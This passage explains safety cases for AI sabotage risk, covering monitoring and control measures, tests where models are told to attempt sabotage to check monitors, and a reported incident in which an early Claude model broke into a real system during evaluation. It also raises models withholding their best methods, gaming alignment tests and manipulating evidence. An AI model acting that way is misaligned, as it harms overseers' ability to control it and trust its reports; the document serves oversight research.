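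### What could support a stronger claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument of this kind about sabotage by their models. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once the risk is harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need some combination of:

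- limits on what models can reach inside the company, with reviews of the code they write
- tests showing that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring or restriction of how models behave and how staff use them
- evidence that models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

METR's review suggests that Anthropic's argument was still mostly of the early kind in July. The later kind is hard to make because it has many parts, and small doubts about each part add up, as Barrett and colleagues calculated. The eight claims in Anthropic's report also depend on one another, so if the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, several others become doubtful too.

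Developers can avoid part of the problem of evaluation awareness by testing the safeguards instead of the model's intentions. They tell a model to attempt sabotage and count how often the monitors catch it, so the test doesn't depend on the model believing the situation is real. This is closer to proof firing a cannon, since the developer chooses the load. A long run of attempts without a miss would put an upper limit on the monitors' failure rate against similar attempts. But a misaligned model might still hold back its best methods, and the next model might have better ones, so the developer would have to keep repeating the test.

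A record of real use is also valuable if somebody has searched it properly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought several supporting claims were weak but agreed that the risk was very low. Weeks of deployment without a major incident had added to its confidence. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a real system during an evaluation in January. This shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed for about seven months, though it does not contradict the released model's record.

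Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how that happened. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model had also had internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

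This is much better evidence than the first search. Still, finding four known incidents out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. Using Claude as the reviewer also risks shared flaws, because Claude may excuse behaviour in a transcript that it would excuse in itself. Anthropic expects this difficulty to grow. Once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, Anthropic wants analysts to consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

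METR (2026) argues that outside evaluators should assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of each model at its release. That would cover models like Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned in training to game them. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgements they cannot examine.

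Anthropic told METR that it had redacted parts of November's study of AI research to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see how much of the argument they have to take on trust.
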